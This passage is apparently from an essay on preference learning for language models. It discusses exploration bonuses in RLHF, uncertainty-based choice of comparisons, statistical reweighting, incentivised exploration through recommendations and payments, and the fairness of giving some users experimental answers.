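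A model's answers can also become uniform before it trains on any preferences. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 language models and found that the most common answer was about twice as dominant among models as among people. In the three cases where the study could compare intermediate stages of training, the largest step toward uniformity came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. A narrow range of answers therefore does not by itself show that users explored too little.

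### Exploration bonuses that favour the familiar

Developers can try to break the loop by making the model explore. Most methods explore passively, by sampling responses at random from the current model, so a response with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear. Some researchers therefore add an exploration bonus when they train the reward model, to raise the scores of responses whose quality is uncertain given the data.

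*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) showed that the standard theoretical form of the exploratory bonus doesn't work as intended. The bonus is the highest reward minus penalty that any language model could achieve with the current scores. Researchers hoped that increasing it would raise the scores of untested responses, because no comparisons keep those scores low.

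Li and colleagues proved that, with the usual KL penalty, training with the bonus leads to the same set of language models as training without it. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a request increases the bonus by 5, but changes neither the fit to the comparisons, which depends only on differences between scores, nor the language model's choice of responses.

With several other penalties, the bonus does harm because it more strongly encourages responses that the reference model was already likely to give. One version of the bonus is largest when the trained model is identical to the reference model, so it discourages any change from that model.

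Li and colleagues tested this on two open models, using another reward model in place of human judges. With the KL penalty, the share of comparisons won against the original models was the same with the theoretical bonus as without it, at 78.42% for one model and 73.11% for the other. With two other penalties, the bonus lowered the share in three of four cases.

Earlier bonuses have sometimes worked in practice because their designers used approximations that changed the formula. In the same tests with the KL penalty, three such bonuses changed win rates by between -1.5 and +1.3 points compared with no bonus. Li and colleagues propose a bonus that cancels the pull towards the reference model, and three versions of it raised win rates by 1.2 to 2.6 points.

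The gain was larger when the model was trained on mathematics problems it rarely answered correctly. Across three mathematics tests, the model found at least one correct answer in 16 attempts for an average of about 62% of problems with the bonus, compared with 57% without it. Exploring unlikely responses therefore seems most useful when the model seldom gives the best answer.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, proved that a developer can efficiently learn the best solution under a KL penalty without a bonus, by drawing one response from the current best model and another from the reference model. But that solution is close to the reference model, and their guarantee weakens exponentially as the penalty gets smaller. A developer who wants a response that the reference model almost never gives therefore has more reason to explore deliberately.

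### What statistical corrections can repair

The standard way to correct for unusual volunteers is reweighting, which counts each comparison in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are enthusiasts, and half of them try the unfamiliar behaviour, but only 2% of the other users do. The developer gets 50 comparisons from enthusiasts and 18 from everyone else, and the raw average is 72%. Counting each enthusiast's comparison twice and each of the others 50 times lowers the average to the correct 53%.

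However, the 18 comparisons now carry 90% of the weight, so the standard error is about 11 points. Reweighting has removed the bias, but the developer still has too few comparisons. Reweighting also requires the developer to know who is an enthusiast and how likely each group is to try the behaviour. Within each group, people who tried the behaviour must have the same preferences as those who didn't. If none of the other 900 users had tried it, the developer would have no comparisons from them to reweight.

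Randomised comparisons avoid much of this guesswork. The developer picks requests at random and shows the user two answers, one of which includes the unfamiliar behaviour, so enthusiasts and others see it equally often. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons include a behaviour that users prefer 60% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is about 5 percentage points. Selection bias returns if many users skip the question, because those who answer may differ from those who don't.

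Nie and colleagues offer two corrections for data in which earlier results determined later trials. The first is to estimate success rates only from results that play no part in choosing what to try next. For example, a team could run each trial twice, using one result to decide whether to continue and the other for the estimate. This removes the bias but uses up half of the trials. The second is to find the success rates that best explain the results, given the rule people used to choose what to try. This reduced both bias and error in the paper's experiments, but it requires the developer to know the rule.

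Researchers have also applied reweighting to the loop itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which a penalty can counteract but not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Rare outcomes then count for more when they occur, and the best solution produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward.

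All of these corrections need at least one relevant result. Reweighting can make one comparison count as much as 50, but it can't create a comparison for a behaviour that nobody tried. Randomising the answers to existing requests doesn't help if nobody has made the relevant request or the model never gives the relevant response. Without a trial, the developer can only extrapolate from other behaviours, and the existing data can't show whether that extrapolation is right.

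## Who can supply the missing exploration

The missing trials can come from people other than the users who expect to lose by them. The developer can generate the kinds of response that the model rarely gives and have people judge them. For requests that users rarely make, the developer has to persuade users to make them, pay them to do so, or find others to take their place. Some users also make a few of these trials on their own because they are optimistic about new options or have unusual needs.

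### Varying the responses

Early methods relied mainly on passive exploration, meaning random sampling from the model, according to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Random sampling can supply responses that are only moderately rare. Suppose the model answers 1% of questions about leases with a full negotiation plan. A batch of 16 answers will include at least one plan about 15% of the time, and a batch of 64 will include one about 47% of the time.

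Someone still has to judge the results. If the developer shows a user the unusual answer next to the usual one, she loses little more than the time it takes to read both. If she sees only the unusual answer, she may waste 20 minutes on a bad plan.

Developers can learn more from each judgment by choosing which answers to compare. For example, they can train 100 slightly different reward models on the same data and look for pairs of answers for which their predictions differ. If all 100 models predict that 90% of people would prefer the first answer, the developer would learn little from another comparison. The same is true if they all predict 50%, because they agree that people are evenly split. But if half predict 90% and the other half 10%, many of them must be badly wrong, and a comparison helps to show which.

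### A tenfold saving in comparisons

Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They started with a version of the open model Gemma that had been trained to follow requests but not yet trained on preferences. They gave the model up to 200,000 requests from an internal collection, on subjects such as writing, coding and science.

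The language model wrote 16 answers to each request, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model had 100 small add-on networks, and each made its own prediction about every pair. The algorithm sent only the pair with the most varied predictions to be judged. After every 64 judgments, it updated both the reward model and the language model before generating more answers. The add-on networks increased the reward model's size by less than 5%, so they needed far less computing power than 100 separate reward models.

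One request was to classify a comment about the water in food as positive or negative. The networks agreed most on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They disagreed most on "positive" and "Neutral.", where a judge's choice shows which answer is right.

Frequent updates caused a problem of their own. In earlier methods of this kind, the language model improved for a while and then suddenly became much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number added to the signal that trains the language model:

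signal for a response = P(response preferred to its rival) − ½ + nudge

The conventional method in their comparison collected judgments on the starting model's answers and only then trained the language model. It needed 200,000 judgments to match what the new algorithm achieved with fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on choosing comparisons had reported savings of two to five times. That work includes *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, a 2024 predecessor by some of the same researchers, which used uncertainty to improve the reward model but left the language model unchanged.

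A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated all the human choices in this experiment. It scored both answers, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and used that probability to draw a choice at random. The same simulator judged the final test, on 1,000 new requests. The experiment shows that the algorithm learns the simulator's preferences with a tenth of the data. Real people may be less consistent, and they may have opinions about unfamiliar answers that the simulator never learned.

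The paper also predicts that a million judgments would be as useful as a billion. This prediction comes from extending fitted curves, and a billion is 5,000 times the largest number of judgments in the experiment.

Other research gives mixed support for choosing which comparisons to annotate. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) matched or beat standard ways of building a dataset while using as little as a sixth of the annotations. Their two new methods favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality because such pairs are good for training the language model, not because they settle disagreements between reward models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared an uncertainty-based method with random choice on the same budget and found random choice hard to beat. A strong model's ordinary answers may already be varied and relevant enough that careful selection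 adds little.

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) explore by choosing a reward function at random from those that fit the comparisons so far. They train a model to score well on that function and compare its behaviour with the previous model's. This avoids exploration bonuses, which are often too hard to compute and, in some language-model experiments, favoured familiar responses. A second version collects many possible comparisons and asks people only about the most informative ones.

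Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also point out that training on a fixed dataset moves the need to explore to whoever collects the data. The same applies to requests. *AERO* (2026) describes methods that choose requests as well as responses, including one that picks the most uncertain cases from a finite set. Such a method can find the most informative lease question in a collection only if someone has put lease questions there. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm takes its requests as given, and they leave choosing them to future work.

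### Persuading users to try something

A developer can recommend that users make the kinds of requests it wants more of. It sees everyone's results, while each user sees mainly her own. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, showed how a platform can use this advantage to get selfish users to explore without paying them. Economists call this incentivised exploration.

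Suppose a chatbot offers two ways of handling a dispute with a landlord, and each gives the same result to everyone who uses it. Option 1 is equally likely to save no time or one hour, an average of 0.5 hours. Option 2 has a 1/4 chance of saving 1.6 hours and otherwise saves nothing, an average of 0.4 hours. The first user picks option 1, and the platform sees the result. Later users know the odds but can't see her result.

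If the platform published the result, the second user would try option 2 only if option 1 had failed. If option 1 had saved an hour, nobody would ever try option 2, even though it has a one-in-four chance of being better.

Suppose the platform instead announces a rule. It will recommend option 2 whenever option 1 failed, and with probability ε when option 1 succeeded. A user who gets this recommendation can't tell which of the two happened. The total chance of getting it is 1/2 + ε/2, and ε/2 of that comes from cases where option 1 succeeded. Given the recommendation, the chance that option 1 succeeded is therefore

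(ε/2) / (1/2 + ε/2) = ε / (1 + ε)

Since a success saves one hour, this is also the time she would expect to save with option 1. She still expects 0.4 hours from option 2, because nobody has tried it and the recommendation says nothing about it. She follows the recommendation if

ε / (1 + ε) ≤ 0.4, which means ε ≤ 2/3

At exactly 2/3, the two options look equally good to a user, and she is then assumed to follow the platform's recommendation. A user who is recommended option 1 knows that it succeeded, so she follows that recommendation too.

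With ε = 2/3, the second user tries option 2 five times in six (1/2 + 1/3), compared with half the time if the platform published the result. Slivkins proved that no other way of revealing information could produce more exploration in a case like this.

The platform can complete the exploration with the third user. It recommends option 2 to her if the second user found it better, or if nobody has tried it yet. She follows the recommendation because, on average, the gain when option 2 has already proved better outweighs the loss when she is the first to try it. From the fourth user on, the platform has both results and recommends the better option. The table shows the average hours each user saves.

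| User | If the platform publishes results | If it only makes recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Each later user | 0.7 | 0.775 |

The second and third users do worse than they would with full information, and everyone after them does better. With seven or more users, the total is higher under the recommendations.

Kremer and colleagues proved that in their two-option model only a limited number of users have to explore, however many come later. They also identified when users can't be persuaded to explore. For example, if option 1 always saved at least half an hour, it could never look worse than option 2's average of 0.4 hours, so no recommendation of an untested option 2 would be credible.

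*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) extended the approach to results that vary by chance and to more than two options. Its method hides each trial among many ordinary recommendations, so a user who gets a recommendation can assume it is probably for her own good. If everyone follows the recommendations, the method also avoids the problem of unusual volunteers, because the people who try an option are not just those who expected to like it.

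The method gets harder to use as the number of options grows. In some cases, the loss while the platform gathers its initial evidence increases exponentially with that number, and Mansour and colleagues suspect this is unavoidable. A chatbot can respond to a practically unlimited range of requests, so a developer could use the method for a short menu of features but not for everything people might ask.

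Some companies already do something similar. Kremer and colleagues cite a co-founder of Waze, who said that the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road. Waze has to limit how often it does this, or drivers will stop using the app.

### What the scheme takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the platform knows what users believe. If they think option 2 saves only 0.2 hours on average, ε can be at most 1/4. If the platform still used 2/3, users who were recommended option 2 would expect option 1 to save 0.4 hours. Too much exploration therefore makes users ignore the recommendation even when option 1 has failed and the advice is good. Mansour and colleagues have a version that needs only limited knowledge of users' beliefs and lets those beliefs differ somewhat.

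Users must also trust the platform to keep to its rule. Once they do, the platform has an incentive to break it by recommending option 2 every time. If users suspected this, they would learn nothing from the recommendation and would go back to option 1. Even users who trust the rule may not behave as the model assumes. Slivkins notes that people may dislike risk, resent being singled out for an experiment, or refuse to follow advice that comes without evidence.

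The platform must also be able to keep past results hidden, as in the disclosure scheme for congested roads. A user who hears from a friend that option 1 saved an hour will ignore a recommendation to try option 2. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, from July 2026, studies users who have outside information that the platform can't see. In its main example, each user has a 50% chance of knowing all the earlier results.

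When some users know the earlier results, no recommendation of the untested option can suit everyone, because informed users will sometimes know that the familiar option is likely to be better. The platform can still get the untested option tried by repeating the recommendation until an uninformed user accepts it. If every user knows the earlier results, neither this nor any other message from the platform will work. The paper also shows that exploration can fail when users won't switch for a small improvement.

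*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform that relies less on users trusting unexplained advice. The platform shows each user the actual results of some earlier users, chosen by a plan fixed in advance. Users in separate small groups see different results, so one group's bad luck with an option doesn't discourage everyone from trying it. Later users see the results of several groups together.

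Chatbot users also get outside information from reviews and benchmark scores, and their needs vary more than in the simple model. Nobody appears to have tested the scheme on these users.

### Paying users or replacing them

A developer can also pay users to try an unfamiliar option. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) studies users who choose whichever option looks best after adding any payment. The smallest payment that works equals the difference in value, as the user currently estimates it, between the option that looks best and the one the developer wants tried. For the email writer, who expects to lose four minutes on a negotiation plan, it is whatever four minutes are worth to her. The developer doesn't know that amount and has to find it by varying the offer. This is harder if users sometimes explore on their own,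 because someone who accepts an offer might have tried the option without it.

Hiding results lowers the payment needed to get a user to explore. In the two-option example, a user who knows that option 1 saved an hour would need a payment worth 36 minutes to try option 2. If she knows only the odds, a payment worth six minutes is enough. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a platform with a budget for payments should spend all of it on the second user, who is the hardest to persuade because nobody has yet tried option 2.

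But payments attract some people more than others. Mansour and colleagues warn that payment for joining a medical trial may appeal more to poorer patients, and that discounts on a new service attract people who care about discounts. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (2024) adds that payments are often infeasible, impractical or unethical. AI users could also send pointless requests just to collect the money.

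The table compares payments with four alternatives. Much of it is inference from how each method works, since direct comparisons on AI users are lacking.

| Method | What it can reach | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to users | Real tasks that users consider too risky to try | Overrepresents people who most want the money |
| Free trials | People put off by the price | Overrepresents bargain hunters and casual tests |
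| Suggested tasks | Uses that people haven't thought of | Reflects the developer's ideas and wording |
| Paid testers | Any task the developer can describe | Testers don't have the users' stakes |
| Synthetic requests | Huge numbers of variations | Reflects what the model writing them finds familiar |

A free trial removes the subscription fee but not the risk of wasting time. It could make users much more willing to try an expensive coding agent, but it wouldn't lead the email writer to ask for a plan, since they can already do that at no extra charge.

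Suggestions help people like Omar, who didn't know that chatbots could write negotiation plans. They won't change Tess's mind unless they also give her a reason to expect a good plan. A developer can show a suggestion to a random half of its users and measure how many more of them try the task than users in the other half. But the people who accept the suggestion may differ from those who don't, so their ratings may not represent all users.

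Paid testers can cover tasks that users avoid, including ones that take hours to check. A property lawyer could review 100 plans for negotiating with a landlord and find legal errors that most tenants would miss. But a tester with an imaginary landlord never finds out whether the plan worked. She also doesn't have to worry about annoying a landlord she will depend on for another year, so she may prefer a bold plan that a real tenant would be afraid to use. Testers are therefore better at judging whether a plan is correct than whether people would want it.

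Synthetic requests, which a language model writes, are the cheapest way to fill a known gap. A developer that notices a lack of questions about leases can generate 10,000 of them, set in different cities and circumstances. It is less likely to discover a use this way that nobody at the company has considered. Models also tend to give more uniform answers than people do, so their requests may be less varied than they look. If another model then judges the answers, the data contain no new human preferences.

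These methods work best together. Synthetic requests can show where a model's answers are poor, experts can check the facts, and a small number of paid users can try the best versions on their own leases. The methods still miss uses that only someone with an unusual problem would think of.

### Who bears the worse answers

One objection is that exploration gives some users worse answers so that others can have better ones. In the example, the second user would save 0.7 hours on average if the platform shared its information with her, but she saves only 0.5 hours by following its recommendations.

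Mansour and colleagues reply that no user does worse on average than she would by ignoring the platform and relying on her own beliefs, and they consider this a form of fairness. This is true, but the standard is low. The second user would also save 0.5 hours without the platform, so when ε is 2/3 she gains nothing from its information. If option 1 succeeded, following a recommendation to test option 2 lowers her expected saving from one hour to 0.4 hours.

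Consent is a stronger defence. The users in the example know the rule, including the chance that they are part of a test. A user who didn't know her place in a line of 100 would have good reason to accept the rule, because she could expect to save about 0.77 hours, compared with 0.70 if the platform published everything. Medical trials also combine consent with hidden results. As Mansour and colleagues understand the rules, patients must receive some information about a trial before they join, but researchers don't have to reveal how earlier patients did.

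But the argument is weaker for someone who knows she is one of the first users or will use the product only once. Accepting a long privacy policy that has a sentence about experiments is also not the same as agreeing to a particular experiment. If the developer asks properly and lets people refuse, those who agree may be unusually adventurous, which would again make the volunteers unrepresentative. The user's consent also doesn't cover other people affected by the answer, such as a flatmate on the same lease.

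Developers can limit the harm by experimenting only where a bad answer wastes a few seconds. This works for the tone of an email, but the largest gaps in exploration are probably in tasks where mistakes are serious or slow to appear, and success with emails is poor evidence about those tasks. Developers also may not know the stakes, since a request for a short email could concern an eviction. Showing the usual answer alongside the experimental one helps only if the user can tell which is better, and she may not notice that a confidently worded plan gets the law wrong.

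Another reply is to spread the burden. If each trial wastes four minutes on average, one person who made 1,000 of them would lose about 67 hours, while 1,000 people who made one each would hardly notice. However, that average can include one person who loses her home, and spreading the trials across more people doesn't make her loss smaller. A bad answer can also harm some people more than others, even if everyone is equally likely to get one. A tenant who can afford a lawyer may have the answer checked, while one who uses a chatbot because she can't afford one may act on it. Compensation doesn't always solve this, because, as Mansour and colleagues say of medical trials, money doesn't fully make up for a bad outcome.

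Avoiding experiments would also leave some people worse off. In the example, publishing every result protects the second and third users, but everyone after them loses 0.075 hours on average. For tasks where a bad answer can do serious harm, a developer can reduce both problems by using paid experts before involving users and by telling users when an answer is experimental. Users who are told can refuse, so the developer will get fewer trials of the tasks it knows least about.
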